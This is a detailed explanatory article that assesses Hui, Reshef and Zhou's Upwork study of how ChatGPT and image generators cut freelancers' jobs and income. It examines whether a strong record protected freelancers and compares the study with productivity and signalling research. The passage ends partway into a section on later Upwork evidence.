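# Xiang Hui's finding that high-quality freelancers were not shielded from generative AI

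## What did Hui and his co-authors claim, and how did they study it?

Generative AI tools, which produce text or images from a written request, reached the general public in 2022. Freelance writers and designers were among the first people whose paid tasks these tools could do. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou were among the first to measure how their work changed, using records from Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance services. They found that freelancers in exposed occupations (those whose tasks a given AI tool can do, such as copyediting for ChatGPT) lost jobs and income compared with other freelancers. They also found that a strong record did not protect freelancers, although earlier research had led many economists to expect that it would.

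Hui and his co-authors have described the harm to high-quality freelancers more strongly outside their research paper than in it. In *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, Hui said that high-quality freelancers "are losing out more than anyone else." In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article for a policy audience, the three co-authors described high-skill freelancers as "disproportionately affected." In the research paper, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) wrote that they found no evidence that high-quality service softens the loss, and only "suggestive evidence" that top freelancers lose more.

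The claim that quality gave no protection is separate from the claim that the best freelancers lost more than others. If freelancers of every standard lost the same share of their work, the first claim would be true and the second false. The authors acknowledged this difference early on. In *Study*, an article for their business school, Koziatek (2023) reported that Hui and Reshef cautioned that the results on skill were suggestive and not definitive.

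Hui teaches marketing and Reshef teaches strategy at Washington University in St. Louis, and Zhou was at New York University when they wrote the paper. They released it as a working paper in August 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published it in 2024. It later won the Olin Award for research with practical impact, according to WashU Olin Business School's *Study of generative AI's impact wins Olin Award* (2025).

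### A market in short jobs

On Upwork, a client posts a job with a description, the skills required and a timeline, and offers either a fixed price or an hourly rate. Freelancers bid for the job, sometimes at the client's invitation, and spend virtual tokens to do so. Before choosing, the client can look at each bidder's profile, which includes client feedback, hours billed, projects completed and amount earned, according to Upwork's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025. Clients can therefore easily see a freelancer's reputation, and in normal times a good one is worth money to the freelancer.

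Effects of a new technology should appear sooner on Upwork than in ordinary employment because, as Hui told Koziatek, "there is little friction in this marketplace." A firm with a salaried copyeditor is bound by a contract, and the copyeditor also attends meetings, answers email and deals with clients, which ChatGPT could not take over in 2022. An Upwork client who wants one document corrected can try ChatGPT first and decide not to post the job.

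Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to jobs with long contracts that combine several tasks. Their data also cover only work done through Upwork, so a freelancer who moved to another source of income would look like one who lost work. They consider this a minor problem, citing earlier research by the economist John Horton that found few freelancers use several platforms at once.

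### The data

In April 2023 the authors collected the public profiles of all the freelancers they could find through Upwork's search, 568,647 people in 215 occupations. They used the job history in each profile to work out which jobs each freelancer had started in each month from January 2022 to April 2023, and how much those jobs paid. They kept only freelancers who had completed at least one job and offered services in a single occupation. They also dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5% or more than 500% of the average of their first five, since some freelancers create fake jobs to build up a record. This left 79,322 freelancers for the study of ChatGPT and about 81,000 for the study of image generators.

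Most of these freelancers found work on the site only occasionally. In an average month, 18% of the ChatGPT sample and 24% of the image sample started a job. Earnings averaged about $181 and $230 a month, respectively, but varied enormously. The typical monthly record for a freelancer shows zero jobs and zero dollars, which affects how the results should be read.

The single snapshot also omits closed accounts. A writer who gave up in February 2023 and deleted the profile does not count as a loss, so the measured harm is probably too small. The data contain no direct measure of freelancer quality, so Hui and his co-authors infer it from past jobs, past income, the skill level of past jobs, hourly rate, success rate and the "Top Rated" badge that Upwork gives to freelancers with good records. They could see the last three only as they stood in April 2023, after the tools had come out.

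### The comparison

Hui and his co-authors use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. They need the second group because freelance work rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose copyeditors went from ten jobs a month to eight while video editors went from ten to nine. The video editors' decline suggests that copyeditors would have lost one job anyway, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is the loss of one job a month, not two.

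The paper's equation does this for every freelancer and month at once:

Yᵢₜ = β (Postₜ × Tᵢ) + Xᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the outcome for freelancer i in month t: the number of jobs started, the income from them, or simply whether the freelancer started any job.
- Postₜ is 1 in the months after the tool's release and 0 before.
- Tᵢ is 1 for freelancers in exposed occupations and 0 for everyone else. Multiplied by Postₜ, it picks out exposed freelancers after the release.
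- β is the number of interest, the extra change among exposed freelancers.
- Xᵢₜ stands for control variables that change over time: the freelancer's average feedback score, past monthly income and number of previous jobs.
- αᵢ is a separate constant for each freelancer, which absorbs anything fixed about that person, such as native language.
- δₜ is a separate constant for each month, which absorbs whatever affected the whole platform at that time.
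- εᵢₜ is the variation left over.

For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, the exposed group is writing, proofreading and copyediting. The authors chose writing partly because earlier research had ranked it among the five occupations most exposed to ChatGPT, and partly because people searched Google for "GPT" together with writing far more often than with any other type of work. For image generators, the exposed group is design, image editing and art. The "after" period begins in April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, although Midjourney followed in July. Each analysis leaves out the occupations exposed to the other kind of tool.

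The results assume parallel trends, meaning that without the new tools, work in exposed and less exposed occupations would have moved in the same way. Nobody can observe that directly, but the authors estimate the gap between the groups month by month. They find that the groups moved similarly before each release, and that work in the exposed occupations then fell relative to the others by an amount that grew over time. This is reasonable support for the assumption, though it cannot rule out some other shock that hit writers in the same winter.

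ChatGPT could also do some of the work in the comparison group. Hui and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate a lower bound, since it leaves out losses common to both groups. That holds if ChatGPT reduced work in the comparison occupations, but if it brought them new work, the estimate would overstate the harm to writers. The design also cannot separate changes in demand (clients hiring less) from changes in supply (freelancers bidding less).

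### Average effects

After ChatGPT's release, monthly jobs in exposed occupations fell by 2.0% (standard error 0.4 points) and monthly income by 5.2% (standard error 1.6 points), relative to other freelancers. After the image tools, jobs fell by 2.1% (0.5) and income by 5.2% (1.9). The chance that an exposed freelancer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points (0.2) after ChatGPT. The authors call this a drop of roughly 10% from baseline, but it is closer to 7% of the sample-wide average of 18%.

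The table shows these estimates beside three of the checks Hui and colleagues ran, with standard errors in parentheses. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Main estimate | No control variables | Matched freelancers | Prior-year comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, after ChatGPT | −0.020 (0.004) | −0.015 (0.006) | −0.022 (0.004) | −0.015 (0.004) |
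| Income, after ChatGPT | −0.052 (0.016) | −0.035 (0.023) | −0.074 (0.015) | −0.095 (0.018) |
| Started any job, after ChatGPT | −0.012 (0.002) | −0.009 (0.003) | −0.012 (0.002) | −0.003 (0.003) |
| Jobs, after image tools | −0.021 (0.005) | −0.032 (0.006) | −0.019 (0.004) | −0.043 (0.005) |
| Income, after image tools | −0.052 (0.019) | −0.022 (0.024) | −0.048 (0.015) | −0.170 (0.020) |
| Started any job, after image tools | −0.014 (0.003) | −0.008 (0.003) | −0.010 (0.002) | −0.035 (0.003) |

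Reading −0.052 as "5.2%" takes some care. Economists often study income in logarithms, where a small change is close to a percentage change, but zero has no logarithm and most of these entries are zero. Hui and his co-authors therefore use the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which equals zero at zero and is close to the logarithm plus a constant for large values. Monthly earnings of $500 transform to 6.91. If a freelancer's earnings fall from $500 to $475, the transformed value falls to 6.86, a change of −0.05, or about 5%. If they fall to nothing, the change is −6.91. In the average, one such freelancer who drops to zero counts about as much as 135 who each lose 5%.

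Chen and Roth (2022) showed in *Logs with zeros?* that estimates of this kind are not true percentages when a treatment moves people to or from zero, because they depend on the unit of measurement. Multiplying the unit by some factor shifts the estimate by roughly the logarithm of that factor times the effect on having any income at all. For ChatGPT, measuring income in cents instead of dollars would add about 4.6 × 1.2 points to the estimated loss, raising it from 5.2% to nearly 11%. The problem affects the size of the estimate but not its direction.

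Chen and Roth suggest Poisson regression as one remedy, since it estimates the percentage change in the average. Hui and colleagues ran one on the number of jobs as a robustness check. It implies that exposed freelancers lost about 14% of their jobs after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 24%, so the familiar 2% may considerably understate the proportional loss. For image tools, the same method's estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

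The matching check compares exposed freelancers with others who had similar past work, income, education, badges, success rates and hourly rates. The losses remain, and those for ChatGPT are slightly larger. The prior-year check compares exposed freelancers' results with their own in the same calendar months a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings. Jobs and income fall here too, although the effect of ChatGPT on starting any job shrinks to almost zero. Because this check leaves out the less exposed occupations, a general slump on Upwork would look like an effect of AI, so the larger income losses in this check deserve less weight.

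The evidence for a fall in income is weaker than the evidence for a fall in jobs. Without the control variables, the fall in jobs remains statistically significant for both kinds of tool, but the fall in income is not significant for either. The authors describe these estimates as largely the same size but noisier, which is generous for image tools, where the income loss shrinks by more than half. Neither version is clearly better. Controlling for past income makes the estimates more precise, but AI can also reduce past income. For example, a writer who loses work to AI in January has a lower past income in February.

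The close match between the losses from the two kinds of tool is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hui and colleagues find it reassuring that different tools, released at different times, produced almost identical losses. But the image estimates changed between the working paper by Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) and the 2024 paper, while the ChatGPT averages stayed the same. In August 2023 Koziatek reported a 3.7% fall in jobs and a 9.4% fall in income for image-related freelancers, nearly twice the published figures.

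## Did better freelancers lose less work, or more?

An average loss of 2% of jobs could hide large differences between freelancers. Clients might have dropped mediocre copyeditors and kept the excellent ones. Hui and colleagues therefore tested whether AI's effect varied with six measures of freelancer quality.

### Measuring quality

Three of the measures describe a freelancer's work on Upwork just before the AI tool came out:

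- Past jobs: the number of jobs on the platform.
- Past income: total earnings on the platform.
- Skill level of past jobs: clients mark each job posting as entry, intermediate or expert level. The authors score these as 1, 2 and 3 and take each freelancer's average.

The other three come from the freelancer's profile page as it stood in April 2023:

- Top Rated badge: whether the freelancer has one.
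- Hourly rate: the price the freelancer asks.
- Success rate: Upwork's score for how well past contracts turned out. Upwork currently subtracts negative outcomes from successful ones and divides by the total.

These measures overlap, so they are not six independent tests. For example, Upwork currently gives the badge only to freelancers who have a success score of at least 90% and earned at least $1,000 in the past 12 months. The skill measure covers only about half of the monthly records, probably because clients keep about half of all job postings private.

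To see whether quality matters, Hui and his co-authors add a term to their equation. For a freelancer with quality Q, the effect of AI becomes:

β + γ × Q

The interaction estimate is γ. If quality protects freelancers, γ should be positive, because the loss shrinks as quality, Q, rises. If γ is zero, the effect is the same at every level of quality. If it is negative, better freelancers lose more, at least on the scale used. For the badge, Q is 1 if a freelancer has it and 0 if not. The other quality measures are transformed with the inverse hyperbolic sine, as are the outcomes, jobs and income.

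### The estimates

The table gives the interaction estimates from the October 2024 version of the paper, with standard errors in parentheses. An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Measure of quality | Jobs, writing | Income, writing | Jobs, image work | Income, image work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past jobs | −0.002 (0.003) | −0.015 (0.013) | 0.004 (0.002) | 0.007 (0.011) |
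| Past income | −0.005 (0.002)* | −0.017 (0.009) | −0.011 (0.002)* | −0.033 (0.008)* |
| Skill level of past jobs | −0.012 (0.006)* | −0.027 (0.017) | −0.031 (0.009)* | −0.088 (0.040)* |
| Top Rated badge | −0.024 (0.007)* | −0.087 (0.033)* | −0.005 (0.005) | −0.039 (0.033) |
| Hourly rate | −0.010 (0.003)* | −0.043 (0.018)* | −0.005 (0.005) | −0.014 (0.019) |
| Success rate | −0.028 (0.007)* | −0.107 (0.030)* | −0.025 (0.005)* | −0.097 (0.037)* |

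Of the 24 estimates, 22 are negative, 14 of them significantly. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24. For writing, five of the six estimates for jobs and three of the six for income are significant. For image work, three of the six are significant for each outcome. No estimate is significantly positive, so none of the measures gives clear evidence that higher quality protected freelancers.

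The number of past jobs is the exception to the general pattern. Having done more jobs is not significantly associated with larger or smaller losses in either group, and the estimates for image work are slightly positive.

### How large are the differences?

Take two writers, one who had earned $1,000 on Upwork before ChatGPT and one who had earned $100,000. The inverse hyperbolic sine turns these sums into 7.6 and 12.2. In the regression for jobs, β is 0.008 and γ is −0.005, so the estimated effects are:

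- With $1,000 of past earnings: 0.008 − 0.005 × 7.6 = −0.030
- With $100,000 of past earnings: 0.008 − 0.005 × 12.2 = −0.053

If the estimates are read loosely as percentages, the first writer lost about 3% of jobs and the second about 5%. The same calculation for monthly income gives −0.10 and −0.18. A hundredfold difference in past earnings is therefore associated with a loss less than twice as large.

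Other measures of quality give gaps of a similar size. The estimated effect on jobs is −0.041 for writers with a Top Rated badge and −0.017 for those without. It is −0.026 for a writer who charges $50 an hour and −0.010 for one who charges $10. In image work, the effect is −0.030 for freelancers whose past jobs were all at expert level and almost zero for those who had done only entry-level jobs.

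The paper's text overstates the differences a hundredfold. Hui and colleagues write that each 1% increase in a writer's past earnings brings a further 0.5% fall in jobs, and Hui repeated the figure in the INFORMS press release. But a 1% increase in past earnings raises their transformed value by only about 0.01. Multiplying that by −0.005 gives −0.00005, or a further loss of 0.005%. If the printed figure were right, a writer with twice another's past earnings would lose a further 35% of jobs, and a writer with eight times the earnings would lose more than all of them. The same mistake affects the paper's figures for income and for image work.

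### The earlier version

In their 2023 working paper, Hui and colleagues made a simpler comparison, splitting freelancers at the median of each measure. Writers with above-median past earnings lost a further 1.2% of jobs, but only at the 10% significance level. Only the badge and the skill level of past jobs showed a difference in jobs at the 5% level, and only the badge did for income. The evidence that better writers lost more therefore looks weaker in this version.

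The 2023 estimates showed a much stronger pattern in image work, where freelancers with above-median past earnings lost a further 7% of jobs and 14% of income, both significant at the 1% level. Image freelancers with many past jobs also lost about 4% more jobs than those with few, a difference that disappeared in the 2024 version. These results are less stable than their small standard errors suggest. The choice of measure cannot be the only reason they changed, because the average losses in image work also changed between versions.

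In their Brookings article, the three co-authors wrote that freelancers with stronger records, "as measured by client feedback," lost more. This version of the claim has particularly little support. They may have meant the success rate, which draws partly on feedback. But the 2023 paper's appendix also splits writers by average client rating, and the better-rated writers lost no more than the others. This is a weak test, because most ratings are close to the maximum of five.

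### Were the best freelancers hurt more?

The 2024 estimates mostly point toward larger losses among better freelancers. Whether those freelancers lost a larger share of their work is another matter, because the scale itself can create the pattern. Hui and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but a simple calculation shows it. Suppose AI costs two freelancers exactly 10% of their jobs:

| Freelancer | Before AI | After a 10% loss | Change on the paper's scale |
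|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 4 jobs a month | 3.6 jobs a month | about −0.10 |
| Occasional | 1 job in 10% of months | 1 job in 9% of months | about −0.009 |

The same percentage loss looks more than ten times as large for the busy freelancer. Freelancers with high past earnings, a badge or a high success score are probably busier than the rest, so we would expect a negative interaction estimate for jobs even if AI reduced everyone's work by the same percentage. For example, the estimated loss for Top Rated writers is about 2.4 times that for other writers. If Top Rated writers were roughly 2.4 times as busy on this scale, equal percentage losses could explain the whole gap.

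For income, the scale could exaggerate or hide the difference between better and weaker freelancers, depending on how regularly each group works. A freelancer whose monthly earnings fall from $2,000 to $1,800 shows a change of about −0.11. One who earns $500 every second month, and then earns nothing in a tenth of those months, shows an average change of about −0.35, although both have lost 10% of their income.

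Measuring income in cents instead of dollars would also change the estimates in the table, by an amount that depends on whether better freelancers became less likely than others to find any work. Hui and colleagues do not report that comparison. When Chen and Roth multiplied the outcome by 100 in ten economics papers that used the same transformation, the estimated effect more than doubled in five.

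A Poisson regression with an interaction term would better test whether strong or weak freelancers lost a larger share of their jobs. The interaction estimate would be zero if AI had taken the same share from both groups. The paper's Poisson check estimates only the average effect, so it doesn't compare the two groups.

The success rate is the only measure that is significant in all four columns, but it is weakened by being almost a yes-or-no measure. It runs from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.46. If every freelancer had either 0 or 1, the standard deviation at that mean would be 0.49, so most values must lie near 0 or 1.

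Many of the zeros probably belong to people who had no score. Until December 2023, freelancers received a score only after completing at least four projects with at least two clients within 24 months, according to Upwork's *Job Success Score Update* (2023). The regression uses the whole sample, so Hui and colleagues must have assigned a value to freelancers without a score, and zero would fit the figures. If so, writers without a score lost about 0.6% of their jobs and no measurable income, while those with a perfect score lost about 3% of jobs and 9% of income. This may only be because writers without a score had little work to lose. When the 2023 paper split writers at the median success rate instead, the difference in jobs was 0.2%, well within what chance could produce.

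It is also unclear whether the paper accounts for changes that affected successful freelancers in every occupation. People tend to slow down after an unusually busy period, with or without AI. Separating this slowdown from the effect of ChatGPT requires a regression term for how better freelancers in less exposed occupations fared over the same months. No such term appears in the tables or the text. If the regression omits it, an ordinary slowdown among successful writers could look like harm from AI.

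### Missing accounts and late measurement

Closed accounts could hide losses among weaker freelancers. Suppose ten of a hundred weaker writers lost all their work because of ChatGPT and closed their accounts before April 2023. If the other ninety lost nothing, the data would show no loss among weaker writers. Better writers would then seem to have lost more work, even if they had not.

Freelancers can also disappear from the data without closing their accounts, if their profiles stop appearing in Upwork's search. Upwork currently makes profiles private after two years without earnings, or after 90 days of inactivity for new users. The rule has changed over the years, and Alexandra H (2019), a freelancer writing on Upwork's forum, objected to profiles going private after 30 days without earnings. The authors have no estimate of how many freelancers they missed. The missing freelancers may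 not be mostly weak ones, since strong freelancers may find it easier to leave for clients elsewhere.

The late recording of the badge, hourly rate and success rate could have the opposite effect. A Top Rated writer who lost most of their clients after ChatGPT's release might also have lost the badge by April 2023. Under the current rules, a freelancer can lose it by earning too little over a year or by being inactive for 90 days. The study would then count that writer among those without a badge, which would make the badge look more protective than it was. Similarly, a writer short of work might have cut their hourly rate and been counted among the cheaper freelancers.

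The negative estimates for writers' badges and rates are somewhat more persuasive because they appear despite a probable bias toward showing protection. The problem of scale still affects these measures as much as the others. The authors fixed past income and the skill level of past jobs before each release, which avoids late measurement, but both may also be higher among busier freelancers.

### Which claim survives?

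Top Rated freelancers lost an estimated 4.1% of their jobs in writing and 2.2% in image work. Both losses remain statistically significant even if the errors in β and γ combine in the least favorable way. The Poisson estimate for writing also suggests that strong freelancers lost work, because that method gives the most weight to freelancers with many jobs.

The study cannot rule out that a good record gave partial protection. Suppose a busy freelancer loses 5% of jobs and an occasional one loses 10%. On the paper's scale, the busy freelancer's change is about −0.05 and the occasional one's is −0.009, so the busy freelancer seems to have lost more despite losing a smaller share. The evidence does show that a good record did not keep freelancers in exposed occupations from losing work, and no measure clearly shows that it reduced their losses. It does not prove that the best freelancers lost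 a larger share of their work than others.

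## Does the finding contradict experiments in which AI helps the less skilled most?

Several studies since 2023 have found that generative AI improves the work of less-skilled people most and that of the best people least, a narrowing of the gap in output known as skill compression. This is compatible with the results from Upwork, where freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and no group clearly gained any. The productivity studies measure how much people produce when they already have work and an AI tool to help with it, while the Upwork study measures who gets work when clients can use the tool too. Skill compression may even help explain why a good record gave freelancers no clear protection.

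### Writing with ChatGPT

The experiment closest to the Upwork setting tested professional writing. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, July 2023), Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email, with bonus pay for quality. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the work from 1 to 7, without knowing which group it came from.

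The experiment ran in January and February 2023, so it covers the same tool and the same winter as the Upwork data on writers. Noy and Zhang estimate that access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%. How people benefited depended on how well they had done without it:

- People with low grades on the first task gained 1 to 2 points and saved about 10 minutes.
- People with high grades kept their grade and also saved about 10 minutes.

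Without ChatGPT, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. The correlation between the two grades was 0.41, compared with only 0.14 with ChatGPT. Luck cannot explain the difference, because someone who got a low first grade through bad luck would tend to do better on the second task in either group.

A third of the group with access to ChatGPT said they submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but most of the editing was brief and superficial, and people who spent longer on it did not get better grades. On average, participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output, so a client could have had the same quality on these tasks without paying a writer.

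This would not hold for all writing. Noy and Zhang chose short tasks that needed no knowledge of a particular company and little factual precision, which suited ChatGPT well. In follow-up surveys, some professionals said ChatGPT was no use in their real jobs because it lacked information about their customers or products.

### Customer support with AI suggestions

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied AI in an ordinary workplace, using data on 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from American small businesses for a large software company. The company gave some of them a tool that suggested replies during chats, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers could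 follow 1,636 agents after they received it.

Managers chose which agents attended the training and when, so stronger agents might have received the tool earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing changes among agents who received the tool with changes among those who did not have it yet or never received it. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 workers, half of them randomly chosen to receive the tool. The pilot gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare the chosen agents with everyone else.

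With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The authors ranked agents by their earlier speed, success and customer ratings. The least-skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, and the most-skilled fifth showed no significant change. The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. Agents with less than a month in the job also gained the most, and those with more than a year resolved no more problems per hour with the tool than without it.

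The software firm trained the tool on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the best agents' methods to the rest, which would explain why the best had little to gain. The small fall in quality may have come from top agents accepting adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves.

These agents did not have to compete for customers because the company gave each chat to whoever was available. An agent whose lead over colleagues had narrowed still received as many chats as before. The authors had no data on wages, the company's overall demand for agents or the kinds of people it hired. They note that a firm might respond to better novices by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that replaces agents.

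### From better output to fewer jobs

An invented example shows how AI can improve a freelancer's work and still cost that freelancer the job. Suppose a client values each point of quality at $1. One freelancer offers work of quality 60 for $20, and another offers quality 90 for $40. AI lifts the first to 85 and the second to 92. The client picks whichever option leaves the most value after paying:

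| Situation | Cheaper freelancer | Better freelancer | AI alone | Client's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 60 − 20 = $40 | 90 − 40 = $50 | – | Better freelancer |
| Only freelancers use AI | 85 − 20 = $65 | 92 − 40 = $52 | – | Cheaper freelancer |
| The client can use AI too | 85 − 20 = $65 | 92 − 40 = $52 | 70 − 0 = $70 | AI alone |

Once freelancers have AI, the better one offers only 7 more points of quality for $20 more, and would have to charge less than $27 to keep the job. If the client can get work of quality 70 from AI for free, the client hires neither freelancer, even though both now do better work than AI alone.

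The productivity studies measure improvements like those from 60 to 85 and from 90 to 92, but they do not include a client who can hire someone else or hire no one.

Real clients differ in how much they care about quality. With the same freelancers and prices, their choices would be as follows:

| Value of a quality point to the client | Before AI | When everyone has AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $0.33 | Hires nobody | Uses AI alone |
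| $0.33 to $0.67 | Cheaper freelancer | Uses AI alone |
| $0.67 to $1.33 | Better freelancer | Uses AI alone |
| $1.33 to $2.86 | Better freelancer | Cheaper freelancer |
| More than $2.86 | Better freelancer | Better freelancer |

The better freelancer keeps only the most demanding clients and gains no new ones. The cheaper, weaker freelancer loses some clients to AI but takes others from the better one. Whether the weaker freelancer ends up with more work depends on how many clients of each kind there are. The gap in work between the two can therefore narrow even if the weaker freelancer gets no more work overall.

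In their 2023 working paper, Hui and colleagues wrote that greater harm to high-quality workers would be "consistent with the growing experimental evidence" that AI helps low-ability workers most. Their reasoning assumes that the supply of freelancers on Upwork changed little in the short run, so a change in relative earnings would reflect a change in how much strong and weak freelancers contribute to a client's project. In the Brookings article, they explained more simply that clients may see less reason to pay extra for a high-reputation freelancer if cheaper ones can produce comparable work.

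The connection is plausible, but it doesn't test either claim about quality. Skill compression would be a natural explanation if the best freelancers did lose a larger share of their work, but if all freelancers lost the same share, clients replacing them with AI would be enough to explain it.

The productivity studies measured how well people did a task. A Top Rated badge may also reflect a freelancer's punctuality and good communication, which ChatGPT does not provide. Narrowing the gap in writing skill therefore makes the badge less valuable only to the extent that clients used it to judge writing.

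The example also leaves out the time AI saves. A writer who finishes each job 10 minutes sooner could charge less or take on more jobs, and lower prices could bring in new clients. Noy and Zhang thought demand for programming might grow a lot if it became cheaper, but were less sure about advertising and communication. If clients want only slightly more writing at a lower price, there will be fewer paid jobs as writers get faster.

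### Three explanations from the authors

In the 2024 paper, Hui and colleagues offered three possible reasons why better freelancers might have lost more.

One possible explanation is that better freelancers do jobs that AI can replace more easily. Two people who both offer writing services may do quite different work. If this explanation is right, the larger loss comes from the kind of job rather than the good record, and strong and weak freelancers who do the same kind of job should have lost equally.

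Another possible explanation is that weaker freelancers were more likely to use AI, which reduced their losses. Hui and colleagues cite the two productivity studies in support. Those studies show that weaker workers gained more from AI, but not that they used it more. In the writing experiment, people's first grades did not predict whether they chose to use ChatGPT. In the customer-support study, agents at all skill levels followed a similar share of the tool's suggestions. Upwork may have been different, because freelancers there had to find ChatGPT for themselves, whereas people in both studies were given a tool and instructions. Even if weaker freelancers used AI no more than others did, they could have lost less because they benefited more from it.

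Hui and colleagues' remaining explanation is price. If AI is a cheap substitute, better freelancers who keep charging more should lose the most work, like the $40 freelancer in the example. The researchers found that high-quality freelancers charged more per job and did not significantly lower their prices after the tools came out.

This evidence is weak because the authors could not see the prices of individual jobs. They divided each freelancer's monthly income by the number of jobs, which they call a rough proxy. This average mixes hourly and fixed-price work and covers only the jobs that freelancers won. Suppose a writer does one $50 job and one $150 job a month, an average of $100. If the writer loses the small job to AI and cuts the price of the large one to $120, the average rises by 20% even though the price of the remaining job fell by 20%.

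The three explanations can all be true. To separate them, researchers would need the prices that freelancers bid, a record of who used AI, and job postings, which would let them compare freelancers who do the same work. Hui and colleagues had none of these.

### Cover letters that no longer help

AI could also hurt good freelancers by making them harder to recognize. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this problem in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com, another large marketplace. Galdin said in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer there receives about 60 applications within a few minutes, so any sign of who is good is very valuable.

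Before ChatGPT, a proposal written for the specific job was a sign of a worker's ability, because writing one took effort that more able workers were more willing to make. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After AI tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job.

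Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data that predate these tools. They then simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information and nothing else changed. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Part of the reason is that more able workers tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers have little except price to judge them by.

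These numbers do not clearly support the claim that the best freelancers lost most, because "ability" here is mostly something a profile does not show. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Their model predicts losses for talented people whose records do not reveal their talent, such as able newcomers, but not necessarily for freelancers with badges and high past earnings. Badges and earnings records might even become more useful once employers stop trusting cover letters.

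Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found evidence of this on the same platform. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a button that writes a tailored cover letter for workers on certain paid plans. They examined more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from before and after the change. The correlation between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages.

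The loss of cover letters as a signal is a poor explanation for the Upwork result because it seems to make a good record more valuable. It should also affect every occupation, since AI can write a proposal for a video editor as easily as for a copyeditor. Much of the effect would therefore cancel out when Hui and colleagues compare freelancers whose work is exposed to AI with others.

### The commoditization of labor

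Another possibility is that AI makes workers more interchangeable, so employers care less about whom they hire. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson developed a theory of how this can lower wages in *The Commoditization of Labor* (2026). Their theory concerns technical change in general, and their examples include fast food, warehouses and customer service.

In their model, a job consists of many tasks. The firm has standardized a share s of them, so that their quality depends on its technology, as with coffee from an espresso machine. The quality of the rest depends on the worker, as with coffee that a barista makes by hand. The output of the job is:

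output = zˢ × ω¹⁻ˢ

Here z is the quality of the firm's technology and ω is how well the worker suits the job. If nothing is standardized, a worker who suits the job twice as well as another produces twice as much. With half the tasks standardized, that worker produces about 41% more, and with 90% standardized, only 7% more.

A firm with good technology then has less reason to be selective, so it lowers its hiring standards and fills vacancies faster. Once enough tasks are standardized, further standardization raises output per worker but lowers average wages, because the firm can easily replace anyone who leaves.

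For Upwork, this suggests that clients would pay a smaller premium for a strong record and give more weight to price. That would explain why quality offered little protection, but the theory does not directly predict that the best freelancers lose the most work, because workers in the model are identical until they meet an employer and then differ only in how well they suit a particular job.

Fukui and colleagues' theory of commoditization cannot explain the overall fall in jobs either. In their model, every task still needs a worker, and standardization makes jobs easier to find. They distinguish this from automation, in which machines take over tasks. The lost jobs on Upwork are more consistent with clients using AI instead of a freelancer.

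The model also fits short freelance jobs poorly, because it assumes that a job lasts and must be refilled whenever a worker leaves. A client who wants one document corrected has no lasting position to fill. In the paper's alternative version of the model, where an unfilled position has no lasting value, standardization still lowers wages, but it also lowers output per worker, because firms hire people who suit the job less well.

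Skill compression and commoditization imply that clients should rely less on a freelancer's record and more on price, while the loss of cover letters implies that they should rely more on the record. Later work on Upwork has tested these predictions by looking at which bids clients accept.

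## Has later evidence supported the finding?

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested whether clients now give less weight to a freelancer's record and more to price. They used data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Their data end almost three years after those of Hui and colleagues. They could not see freelancers' bids, so they studied who won contracts.

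### Strong profiles and low prices on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang divide each freelancer's profile into four parts:

- Self-presentation: the title, description and skill tags.
- Credentials: education, past employment and portfolio.
- Reputation: earlier contracts, client feedback and badges.
- Price: the hourly rate the freelancer asks.

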